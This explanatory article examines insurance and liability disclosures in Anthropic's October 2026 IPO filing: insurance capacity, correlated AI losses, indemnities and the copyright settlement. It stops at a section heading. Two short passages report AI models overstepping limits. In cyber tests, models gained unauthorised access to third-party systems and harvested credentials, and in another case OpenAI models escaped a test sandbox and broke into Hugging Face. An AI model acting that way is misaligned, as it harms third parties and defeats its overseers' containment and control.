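# Insurance and liability disclosures in Anthropic's October 2026 S-1

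## What Anthropic filed, and how to read its risk disclosures

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, publicly filed an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the sale of shares and bonds. An S-1 is the registration statement a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. It contains the prospectus, the document on which investors are supposed to base their decision. The prospectus includes risk factors, which describe what could make the investment lose value.

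Four of Anthropic's disclosures bear directly on insurance and liability. The company warned that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than insurers can cover. It has promised to compensate customers, with no upper limit, under agreements called indemnities. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, has required it to provide information. The company also reported rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance, which covers claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it.

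### From draft to trading

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 to the SEC on 1 June 2026 and filed the public version in October. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company said it had applied to list its Class A shares on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT, but it left the number of shares and the price blank. Such blanks are usual, since a company can amend its S-1 until the SEC declares it effective. Only then can the company sell the shares.

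EconoTimes' *Anthropic Told Bankers IPO Pricing Figures Were Inaccurate, Reuters Reports* (2026) says that an amendment of 2 November left the blanks in place. Anthropic filled them on 10 November in Amendment No. 2, which offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026). The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, and trading began the next day. On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale had closed with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each. Gross proceeds were about $93.5 billion, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold part of their holdings. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares in a private sale at the same price.

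Anthropic's initial public offering was the largest in history, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and ended their first day just over $97, which was 17% above the offer price according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a digest of press reports, gives a low of $73.85 the following week, well below the offer price, and a close of $106.45 on 30 November. The Chinese outlet 钛媒体 reported that the price reached a record $124.17 on 4 December and fell to $114.44 the same morning.

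The risk factors are now part of a prospectus that people have relied on to buy shares, and some of those buyers have at times held shares worth less than they paid for them.

### What a risk factor is for

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for the parts of a filing outside the financial statements, requires every company that goes public to include a risk factors section. The section must discuss the material factors that make the company's shares a speculative or risky purchase. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it important. For events that may never happen, the US Supreme Court held in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) that materiality depends on both how probable the event is and how much it would matter to the company. A remote event can therefore be material if the damage would be great enough, so a catastrophe can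 appear in the same section as ordinary warnings about competition, regulation and hiring.

The company does not have to estimate the probability or cost of any of these risks, or rank them. In 2020 the SEC changed Item 105 to cover "material" risk factors instead of the "most significant" ones, partly hoping to make risk sections shorter and more specific. It also told companies to put generic risks at the end, and to add a summary of at most two pages if the section is longer than 15 pages.

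Lawyers still have good reason to include too much. An investor who loses money may be able to sue over a material risk the company left out, while adding another paragraph has almost no downside. Nobody at the SEC removes the excess or vouches for the rest. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved the securities nor "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

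The presence of a risk in a prospectus is therefore poor evidence that management expects it. The statements of fact among the warnings are more informative. For instance, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity tests (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In one case, the model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed an individual's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. Investors can weigh these reports of actual events differently from warnings about what could happen.

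Three of the four disclosures on insurance and liability describe existing facts or obligations. The FTC has already made its demand. The indemnities are contract terms, though nobody yet knows what they will cost. The company has to pay for directors' and officers' insurance whether or not anyone sues. The fourth disclosure, the warning about insurers' capacity that the press quoted, is a judgment about an event that has not occurred, in a market Anthropic does not control.

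### An extreme risk section, or a mild one

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, for Fortune, that the risk factors section takes up about 94 pages of a filing of roughly 300. For Axios, Mills compared the section's word count across technology companies: 69,800 for Anthropic, 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta, which went public as Facebook in 2012. No one expects Quantinuum's products to end civilization, but its section is still more than three times as long as Meta's. Length therefore probably reflects current drafting habits and the complexity of a business at least as much as danger.

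Anthropic's statement that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" set off the coverage. Reuters had reported those words on 29 September, almost a month before the public filing. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) printed the whole sentence, which is much more guarded. It opens with "Concerns have been raised" and attributes them to people "within our organization" as well as to outside researchers, regulators, policymakers and others in the industry. The concern is that "sufficiently advanced AI systems" could pose these risks without appropriate safeguards, oversight and security, particularly if someone misused or weaponized them or let them run with a high degree of autonomy. The sentence doesn't mention Claude or include any numbers.

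*Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (Direct Message News, 2026) goes through these conditions and gives a fair paraphrase of the warning: serious people, some of them at Anthropic, think that systems like the company's could end humanity if the safeguards fail. The article quoted the sentence from the prospectus on 20 November in the same words that ABC News had printed in October, so the amendments do not seem to have changed it.

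Two opposite readings of the disclosures circulated within days. Nolan wrote that the prospectus contained "perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures ever seen" from a company trying to go public. Mills went further, calling Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" and describing its paperwork as unusually candid. Senator Elizabeth Warren took up this reading too, according to Direct Message News, writing to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the risks called for more scrutiny before they became entangled with public markets.

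Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, went through the S-1 at length and came away with nearly the opposite impression. The first of ten takeaways in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) is that existential risk comes up briefly and "only in the passive voice", while Anthropic treats the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend as mostly prosaic. Mowshowitz argues that the company wants credit for a grand mission but also wants to sound like a normal business, and ends up "downplaying the danger quite a lot". Mowshowitz also considers most of any S-1 repetitive boilerplate, but insists that some parts matter.

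The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the two sides measure against different things. Nolan and Mills compare Anthropic's prospectus with other prospectuses, in which companies do not usually mention the end of humanity at all. Mowshowitz compares it with what Anthropic's own people say elsewhere, and there the contrast runs the other way. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan's article recalls. In September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning, a colleague gave odds of extinction above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*. Set beside such figures, "concerns have been raised" is mild. (A third yardstick is the reader's own estimate. The blogger Reece (2026) greeted the Reuters report with a yawn and put the risk to humanity at zero.)

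Before the filing came out, Semafor jokingly drafted the risk factor that Anthropic's lawyers might write. It opened by saying there was no guarantee that the company's products would not "precipitate the collapse of civilization". In the actual filing, the lawyers attributed the danger to advanced AI in general and described it as a concern held by other people, including their own colleagues.

Mowshowitz has the stronger argument about the existential-risk sentence. It takes up 61 words in a section of 69,800 and commits Anthropic's management to very little. The website The State of AI argued that Anthropic had long been able to talk about existential risk with few consequences, and even used such talk to stand out from competitors. In its view, a prospectus changes this because risk factors are statements of what management believes could go wrong, made under legal liability. That is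 sound as a general point, but it applies less to this sentence, in which Anthropic states that concerns exist, which is easy to defend, and leaves open whether management shares them.

Anthropic wrote more directly elsewhere in the section, and those passages support the Fortune and Axios reading well. The company stated in its own voice that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". It wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give meaningful help to people trying to build chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. It conceded that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have already got around them. These passages describe harm for which someone might seek compensation, which matters more for insurance than the fact that none of them is about extinction.

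### The insurance terms

An insurance policy's limit is the most it will pay, and the retention is the first part of a loss, which the insured company pays itself. Few insurers want to carry a very large limit alone, so a big company buys policies from several insurers and stacks them into an insurance tower. Each insurer above the first pays only after the policy below has run out.

A hypothetical company might have a retention of $50 million and, above it, a $1 billion tower of ten $100 million policies. The insurer at the bottom pays for losses between $50 million and $150 million, the next one pays for losses between $150 million and $250 million, and so on up to the top of the tower at $1.05 billion.

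| Size of the loss | Insurers pay | The company pays |
|---|---|---|
| $30 million | nothing | $30 million |
| $400 million | $350 million | $50 million |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

If the loss is $400 million, the arrangement works as intended. Three policies pay in full, a fourth pays half its limit, and the other six insurers pay nothing. If the loss is $3 billion, every policy pays its full limit and the company still owes $1.95 billion on top of its retention. The figures in the table also apply only if the policies cover the loss. Companies buy separate towers for different kinds of claim, and a customer with an indemnity claim generally can't collect from the directors' and officers' tower.

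Insurers can buy reinsurance, which passes part of the risk they have taken to other insurers. If the insurer at the bottom of the tower has reinsured 60% of its $100 million policy, a total loss on that policy costs it $40 million and its reinsurers $60 million. The insured company still collects the full $100 million from the insurer that sold the policy. But reinsurance affects how much coverage the company can buy. An insurer that can share a risk will offer a higher limit than its own capital would support, and one whose reinsurers refuse a type of risk will offer less coverage for it or none.

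Capacity is the largest loss that an insurer, or all insurers together, are able and willing to cover. A company that needs more coverage than its $1 billion tower of policies provides can normally buy more through its broker. Anthropic's warning concerns a loss so large that a company trying to insure against it might run out of insurers to buy from.

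## Why insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident

Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", has the capacity to cover. Nolan quoted this wording on the day of the filing. Anthropic also said its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) paraphrases the company as saying that insurers might also lack the expertise.

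Each of these claims could be true without the others. A company can buy too little insurance even when insurers would sell it more. Insurers can also have enough money to pay for a loss and still refuse to cover it because they don't know how likely it is.

The claim that a catastrophe could exceed Anthropic's own policies is the easiest to accept, since a large enough loss will exceed any company's coverage. Anthropic's insurance has already fallen short once, when it did not fully pay for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The claim that no single insurer could cover a catastrophe is also unremarkable. The claim that the whole industry might be unable to cover one is more unusual, and Anthropic hedged it with "potentially".

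### How capacity is formed

An insurer expects to pay ordinary claims out of premiums. For bad years it needs capital, or surplus, the amount by which its assets exceed what it owes. Private US property-casualty insurers, which cover buildings, vehicles and liability, had a combined surplus of $1.30 trillion at mid-2026, up from $1.13 trillion a year earlier, according to Verisk's *U.S. PC insurers post strong underwriting gains through first half of 2026* (2026). The NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, gave a similar figure of $1.27 trillion for the end of 2025 in its *2025 annual property and casualty and title insurance industries analysis report* (2026).

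The broker Aon put global reinsurance capital at a record $800 billion, according to *Record $800bn reinsurance capital offers insurers growth opportunities heading into 1.1* (Jimenez-Sanchez, 2026). Of this, $144.5 billion is alternative capital, which comes from outside investors through catastrophe bonds and similar arrangements. The total had grown by $15 billion in six months (Global Reinsurance, 2026). Another broker, Gallagher Re, counted $648 billion of capital dedicated to reinsurance at the end of 2025, according to *Reinsurance Capital Hits Record $648 Billion in 2025, Gallagher Re Reports* (ProgramBusiness, 2026). Adding the American surplus to the global reinsurance figure to get $2.1 trillion would count the capital of reinsurers based in the United States twice, because Verisk's surplus figure already includes it.

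Nearly all this capital already backs other promises. Verisk estimates from its models that insured catastrophe losses average $171 billion a year worldwide, including $117 billion in the United States. Actual losses have exceeded $120 billion for six years in a row, according to Gallagher Re figures in Insurance Business' *Cedants secure double-digit rate cuts as reinsurance capital hits record high*. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 remains the costliest single event for insurers, at about $65 billion then and more than $100 billion in today's prices. The January 2025 Los Angeles wildfires cost them about $40 billion.

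Insurers also limit how much they will risk on one customer. New York law bars an insurer from exposing more than 10% of its surplus to a single risk, after deducting reinsurance. An insurer with a surplus of $5 billion could therefore keep at most $500 million of any one risk, and in a new field most insurers take on far less. The highest limits from specialist AI insurers are $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. If 30 insurers each offered an AI company $20 million, it would have $600 million of coverage, however large their surpluses were.

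Solvency rules require an insurer to hold more capital when it takes more risk. American states calculate an insurer's minimum capital from the risks in its investments, unpaid claims and policies, and they can take over an insurer that falls too far below that minimum. The European Union requires enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Under either system, an insurer that wants to cover more AI risk must raise capital, give up other business or find a reinsurer.

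Insurance is a trillion-dollar industry, but it can offer a single AI company little cover for emerging AI risks. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of such cover through Aon. Kevin Kalinich, an Aon executive, said the industry did not yet have enough capacity for companies that develop AI models. By contrast, a single Fortune 500 company can buy several billion dollars of cover for well-understood risks such as property damage, according to CSIS.

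The insurance industry as a whole has ample capital. Jimenez-Sanchez reported that in 2026 reinsurers cut prices by double-digit percentages on most property business, while their return on equity averaged 15.5%. Companies in that position would normally look for new risks to insure. But a catastrophic AI incident would expose Anthropic mainly to liability claims, and conditions are worse in liability insurance. Robert Gordon of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, which published the industry results with Verisk, said that losses on bodily injury and commercial liability kept getting worse in the first half of 2026.

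### Ten thousand policies with one cause

The best reason to think that AI could strain even a well-funded insurance industry is accumulation, in which one cause produces claims on many policies at once.

Suppose insurers sell 10,000 policies to companies that use AI, each with a $5 million limit and a 1% chance per year of a claim for the full amount. On average, 100 customers claim each year, so the expected annual loss is $500 million.

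If the claims are independent, like house fires in different cities, the total stays close to that average. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 claims, worth about $50 million. Even in the worst year out of a hundred, insurers would pay about 124 claims, totaling about $620 million.

Now suppose that all the claims share a single cause, which again has a 1% chance of occurring each year. If it occurs, it triggers every claim, and otherwise there are none. The expected annual loss is still 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. But on average, the insurers pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $50 billion in the other year.

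| | Independent claims | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $500 million | $500 million |
| Standard deviation | about $50 million | about $5 billion |
| 1-in-100 loss | about $620 million | $50 billion |
| Yearly premium per policy | about $51,000 | about $500,000 |

The premiums in the last row rest on two assumptions. The insurers must be able to pay the 1-in-100 loss from that year's premiums and their capital, and their shareholders want a 10% yearly return on that capital for putting it at risk. With one shared cause, the insurers could collect $5 billion in premiums and set aside $45 billion of capital. The premiums then pay for the $500 million expected loss and a return of $4.5 billion to shareholders. (The calculation leaves out expenses and investment income.)

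Customers with the same average loss therefore pay ten times as much. Few companies would spend $500,000 a year on a policy that pays at most $5 million and has a 1% chance of paying anything. The market could disappear long before insurers ran out of money, because too few customers would pay the price insurers needed to justify risking their capital.

Reinsurance helps less than usual with a catastrophic AI incident. Reinsurers take on parts of many insurers' risks, expecting that they will not all lead to losses in the same year, but a shared cause can produce those losses together. Insurers could also satisfy the European 1-in-200 solvency test without setting aside any capital for a shared failure that had a 1-in-250 chance of happening each year.

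Businesses that use the same AI model are exposed to this kind of shared cause. Thousands of otherwise unrelated companies run Claude, and Anthropic can change a model for all of them at once. A defect could produce the same mistaken medical diagnosis in many hospitals or the same bias in many employers' hiring, two examples CSIS gives. An attacker who learns how to manipulate the model in one company's software may be able to do it elsewhere. Kalinich said insurers can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

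Accumulation also makes insurers more cautious about covering Anthropic itself. An insurer that sells Anthropic a $25 million policy can lose at most $25 million on it, but it may also have sold cyber or professional liability policies to hundreds of Claude's business users, and a serious failure of the model could bring claims from them in the same week. The insurer would therefore have good reason to offer Anthropic less coverage than its capital allows.

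Most groups of customers fall somewhere between the two columns. A hospital and an advertising agency may receive the same wrong answer and suffer very different losses, or none if someone checks it. Some companies run older versions of a model or switch between suppliers. If a shared failure led to full claims from only a tenth of the customers in the example, insurers would pay $5 billion, ten times the expected loss, but the industry covers larger losses from hurricanes.

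The best-known test so far is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the cybersecurity company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in direct losses and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that. Low policy limits and waiting periods (the hours an outage must last before a policy starts to pay) helped keep the insured share down.

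CSIS cites the CrowdStrike outage as a precedent, but also argues that cyber losses have a natural limit that AI losses lack, because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. In the outage, however, shared software failed at many companies at once, so AI differs from ordinary software in degree. The difference could still be large, because companies use the same few models for such a wide range of tasks.

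The cyber insurance market is also small compared with the hypothetical loss. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, estimated that customers worldwide paid about $15 billion in cyber premiums in 2024. Covering a $50 billion loss from cyber premiums alone would take more than three years of premiums at that level, even if insurers paid no other claims.

### Too little to go on

In the worked example, the insurers knew the probability of a claim and the cost of each one, but real underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price, don't know either for a catastrophic AI incident.

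In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. CSIS reports that the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied them to generative AI in October 2025 and found that it failed three outright. Two of these are the maximum possible loss, for the reasons above, and the information gap between insurer and customer. CSIS names the third in one place as the average size of a loss and in another as the frequency of losses, and insurers have poor data on both.

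To show how widely AI losses vary, CSIS lists an award of 812 Canadian dollars over a wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, a $110 million defamation claim against Google, and Anthropic's copyright settlement. It attributes all four to AI systems that confidently generate false content. That explanation fits two of them poorly, because criminals used a deepfake to defraud Arup, and the writers who sued Anthropic objected to how it had obtained their books. The list is still useful evidence of the underwriter's problem, because events this different do not provide a loss history for any one type of loss.

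Even a good record of past losses could quickly go out of date. According to figures in CSIS, the number of US lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 137% from 2024 to 2025, and the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use in an attack fell from more than two years in 2018 to about 10 hours in 2026. A customer may also replace the model several times before a one-year policy expires.

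The customer also knows far more than the insurer about which model it runs, what it uses the model for and who checks the results. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, whose members insure risks in the London market, surveyed 144 participants and acknowledged that their answers mostly reflected opinion rather than data. Insurers may also lack access to the models. Anthropic has restricted Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, to approved users. Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that such restrictions, along with public tests that no longer distinguish between the best models, left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

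After an AI incident, the parties may disagree about what caused it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If such a break-in caused a large loss, lawyers could blame the model's behavior, the design of the test, a flaw in the software meant to contain the model, or the victim's own security. Each explanation might make a different insurer liable. CSIS notes that coverage under some cyber policies depends on the actions of a "user", and that an AI agent acting on its own may not count if the term means an employee or contractor. OpenAI and Hugging Face also had no contract with each other that could have settled in advance who would pay.

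Insurers can cover some AI risks, though. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold insurance for the performance of AI systems, agreeing on an accuracy target with the customer and paying if the system falls short. This kind of insurance depends on measuring how well a system does a narrow task, and nobody has a comparable way to measure the chance that a general model helps someone build a weapon.

Cyber insurance took about 20 years to become an established business, partly because insurers learned from a series of large data breaches between 2013 and 2017. Better data could similarly increase insurers' capacity to cover AI risks, since insurers who trust their estimates need less margin for error. But better data would not make customers' losses independent or reduce the size of the $50 billion loss in the worked example.

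### What other companies tell investors

Warnings about inadequate insurance are common in American securities filings. Cybersecurity companies routinely write that their insurance might not be enough for a serious breach, that it might become unavailable on reasonable terms, or that an insurer might refuse to pay. Biotechnology companies give much the same warnings about claims from patients and clinical trials. Anthropic's statement about its own policies is so similar that investors learn almost nothing about AI from it. Such warnings do not usually add that all the world's insurers together might be unable to cover the company's worst accident.

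The nuclear industry is a closer comparison. US law requires the operators of large reactors to buy the maximum private liability insurance available, which has been $500 million per site since 2024. A bad accident could cost far more. The operator of Japan's Fukushima plant has paid well over $50 billion in compensation since the 2011 disaster. Owners of American nuclear plants therefore have to explain to investors the gap between the available private insurance and the possible damage, and the federal scheme that fills part of it.

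SpaceX and other rocket companies work under a similar rule. To launch from the United States, they must insure against claims from the public up to an amount that the government sets. That amount can't exceed $500 million, or the most coverage available on the world market at a reasonable cost if that is less. Congress has already allowed for the possibility that insurers won't offer enough coverage.

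Anthropic's warning is unusual mainly because software companies do not normally put themselves in the same position as reactor operators. Insurers can also picture nuclear accidents and rocket crashes more easily than a catastrophic AI incident, because those accidents start at a known site and engineers can estimate how far the damage might spread. The sentence Nolan quoted gives no scenario or amount, so investors have to work out for themselves how large a loss Anthropic had in mind.

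### Which losses are too large

An incident can cause much more harm than insurers pay for. In 2015 the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge studied a hypothetical cyberattack that blacked out 15 US states and Washington, DC. They estimated that it would cost the US economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the worst version. Insurers would have paid between $21 billion and $71 billion, because much of the damage fell outside their policies or above the limits.

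Liability insurance would leave the same gap after an AI incident, because it pays only what the insured company legally owes. Claimants would first have to show that Anthropic was responsible. According to EconoTimes, the company also mentions regulatory costs and damage to customers' trust among the possible consequences. More insurance capacity would not help with those losses, because liability insurance does not compensate a company for customers who leave, and the law often prevents companies from insuring against fines.

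A successful claim for $1 billion would be more than three times OpenAI's reported cover, but less than 0.1% of the surplus of US property-casualty insurers. Insurers could easily pay a large loss like this if they had agreed to, but they are reluctant to promise so much to one AI company.

Insurers could also absorb the $50 billion loss from the worked example, which would take about 4% of the US surplus and is less than Katrina cost them. They have paid for a liability disaster on this scale before. AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, has estimated the US industry's ultimate asbestos losses at about $100 billion, though those claims arrived over several decades. A sudden AI loss of that size could ruin insurers with many affected customers, even if the industry as a whole survived.

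It is reasonable to doubt that the whole insurance industry could cover a loss of several hundred billion dollars. A $400 billion loss would use up almost a third of US insurers' surplus, and insurers could not spend all of their surplus on one incident because they need capital to back every house, car and business they cover. Their capital might also shrink in a crisis that severe, because they keep it largely in bonds and shares, whose prices could fall.

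A pandemic could easily cause more harm than private insurers could pay for. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, including the value of lives lost and damage to health. If somebody caused an equally bad pandemic with help from an AI model, and courts held the developer responsible for a tenth of the harm, the developer would owe $1.6 trillion. That is more than the entire surplus of the US property-casualty industry. Such a pandemic would be an extreme case of the weapons risk that Anthropic describes.

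No amount of capital would make human extinction insurable. Insurance shifts losses from the people who suffer them to others who can better afford them, which requires somebody to make a claim and somebody else to pay it. The warning about insurers' capacity can therefore only concern disasters that leave enough people, courts and functioning banks to settle and pay claims.

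## Who pays the losses that insurance does not cover

Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its settlement of a copyright lawsuit that three authors filed in 2024 over pirated copies of their books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, meaning copyright law allows it without permission. But he also found that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library". The court scheduled a trial for December 2025 to decide how much the company owed. *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit* (Brittain, 2026), a Reuters report, put the potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic settled before the trial for $1.5 billion, the largest known copyright recovery in the United States, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval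 on 20 July 2026.

The possible damages varied so widely because US copyright law lets a court award from $200 to $150,000 for each work, without proof of what the owner lost. The settlement covers 482,460 works, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

| Award per work | Total for 482,460 works |
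|---|---|
| $200, the lowest possible | $96 million |
| $750, the usual minimum | $362 million |
| about $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $150,000, the highest possible | $72 billion |

Damages in the hundreds of billions would have required the maximum award for many more of the 7 million books. Even for the works on the final list, the highest possible total was 750 times the lowest. An insurer pricing this risk would have had to guess where in that range a judge or jury would set the damages.

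Some authors objected that $1.5 billion was too little. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), Martínez-Olguín answered that a multi-billion-dollar verdict could have been a risk for the authors too, because courts have repeatedly warned that enormous statutory awards may violate due process. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) noted that several appeals followed. The settlement also leaves Anthropic open to new lawsuits, because the authors gave up only their claims over copying up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over what Claude writes or over anything the company has done since.

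Much less is known about how much the insurers paid. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Anthropic was partly using its own funds, and EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (May 2026) said it was still unclear how much the company would pay directly. If Anthropic had the $300 million of cover reported for OpenAI, and its insurers paid all of it, the company would still have owed $1.2 billion. The insurers might also have had grounds to pay less than their limits, because California law does not let them cover losses that a customer causes willfully. They could have argued that Anthropic's downloading of pirated books was deliberate.

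The settlement terms also linked the authors' payments to Anthropic's fundraising. The final $450 million was due on 25 September 2027, or 30 days after a qualifying funding event if that came first, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The share sale moved the deadline up to December 2026 (Entangled Text, *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors*, 2026). The first payments, planned for the week of 23 November, were about $2,203 per book. This is about 70% of each award, the same as the share of the $1.5 billion due before the final installment.

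### Self-insurance

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to pay for lawsuits with investors' money. Dey (2025), summarizing the report for Reuters, noted that one source disputed the $300 million figure for OpenAI's insurance cover and put it much lower. All the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI would need if it lost several multibillion-dollar cases. OpenAI had about $60 billion in investor funds at the time and was considering setting some aside for claims, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

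OpenAI had also discussed creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. The owner pays premiums to the captive, which sets the money aside for claims. A captive can also buy reinsurance, sometimes from reinsurers that would not deal with the owner directly. Without reinsurance, a loss still falls on the owner's shareholders. If a new captive has $500 million, the owner must cover any claims above that amount.

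The oil company BP relied on a captive insurer before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, in which 11 workers died and a damaged well leaked oil into the Gulf of Mexico for months. The captive covered up to $700 million, but the disaster eventually cost BP about $65 billion. BP survived by selling assets, suspending its dividend and spreading the payments over many years. A large company can pay far more than its insurance covers if it has valuable assets and its business keeps running.

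According to EconoFact, the AI companies were interested in self-insurance because they faced lawsuits before the industry was profitable and had little except venture funding and insurance to pay for them. Anthropic's finances have changed a great deal since then.

### A $30 billion loss

Suppose Anthropic owed $30 billion after an AI incident and had the hypothetical $1 billion insurance tower from the first section. The insurers would pay $1 billion and Anthropic the other $29 billion.

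It could afford to. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as showing about $131 billion on hand. The public and private share sales in November brought that to about $249 billion, before fees, so the loss would take about 12% of it. (The total ignores whatever the company has earned or spent since the date of the S-1's accounts.)

Anthropic's reported loss for the first half of 2026 makes its finances look much weaker than its cash flow does. EconoTimes reports a net loss of $80.748 billion on revenue of $16.286 billion. Mowshowitz attributes the loss to a rise in the value of notes that Anthropic had issued to investors, and puts cash flow for the same six months at a positive $3.9 billion.

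Investors can exchange some notes, which are a form of debt, for shares. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion through notes that convert into 10 million shares worth $100 each. If the share price rises to $500, the notes are worth $5 billion. A company that reports such notes at market value must then record a $4 billion loss, even though it has paid no extra money. When the investors convert the notes, the debt disappears and the other shareholders own a smaller part of the company. This kind of loss does not reduce the cash available to pay victims of an accident.

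Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power are a bigger concern. Mowshowitz and Parekh (2026, *AI*) both put them at roughly $800 billion. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives a smaller figure of $417 billion for future leases of computing capacity and infrastructure. These payments fall due over years, and Anthropic would normally make most of them from revenue. Its cash would cover less than a third of the larger figure.

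A catastrophic incident could increase Anthropic's debts while reducing its revenue, because customers might leave or the government might restrict the model involved. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its models over national security concerns, and later lifted the order (Rozen, 2026, *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI*). A longer restriction after a disaster would leave the company paying for computers it could not fully use. Anthropic would also find it harder to sell more shares, because the share price would probably have collapsed.

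At its third-quarter rate of profit, Anthropic would take almost four years to replace the $29 billion from profits alone. Mowshowitz cites revenue of $16.8 billion for the quarter and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which gives a profit of about $1.8 billion. Anthropic has been growing quickly, so it could take much less time if its business survived the incident intact.

### When damages exceed a company's assets

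The table below assumes that Anthropic could use all $249 billion for compensation, which is generous because its suppliers and lenders would want to be paid too. The two larger losses come from the previous section.

| Damages owed | Insurers pay | Anthropic pays | Victims lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $1 billion | $29 billion | nothing |
| $400 billion | $1 billion | $249 billion | $150 billion |
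| $1.6 trillion | $1 billion | $249 billion | $1.35 trillion |

Victims generally cannot collect uninsured losses from a company's shareholders, who risk only what they invested. If the company goes bankrupt, lenders can first take the value of any assets pledged to them. Victims usually share what is left with the other creditors, and may wait years for payment. The asbestos manufacturer Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and the trust it set up for victims has for years paid only about 5% of the value it assigns to each claim.

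A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court might order. The law professor and economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such a company has too little reason to take care, because it ignores the part of the harm that it could never pay for. It also takes on too much dangerous activity and has less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover damages to other people that it could not have paid itself.

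Suppose a company with $250 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and can remove that risk by spending $500 million on safety. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the spending is worthwhile for society. But the company can lose only $250 billion, so its own expected loss is $250 million. If it considered only its own money, it would skip the precaution.

Executives at real companies have other reasons to be careful, because they can lose their jobs, their reputations and the value of their shares, and in some cases go to prison. The threat of losing everything it owns also gives a company a strong reason to be careful, even if its assets would not cover the harm. Anthropic would be unable to pay only if losses reached hundreds of billions of dollars, but a developer with $100 million could not pay for a $1 billion accident. If a small company can release a model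 capable of helping someone build a weapon, its inability to pay matters more than Anthropic's.

### How the nuclear industry shares the cost

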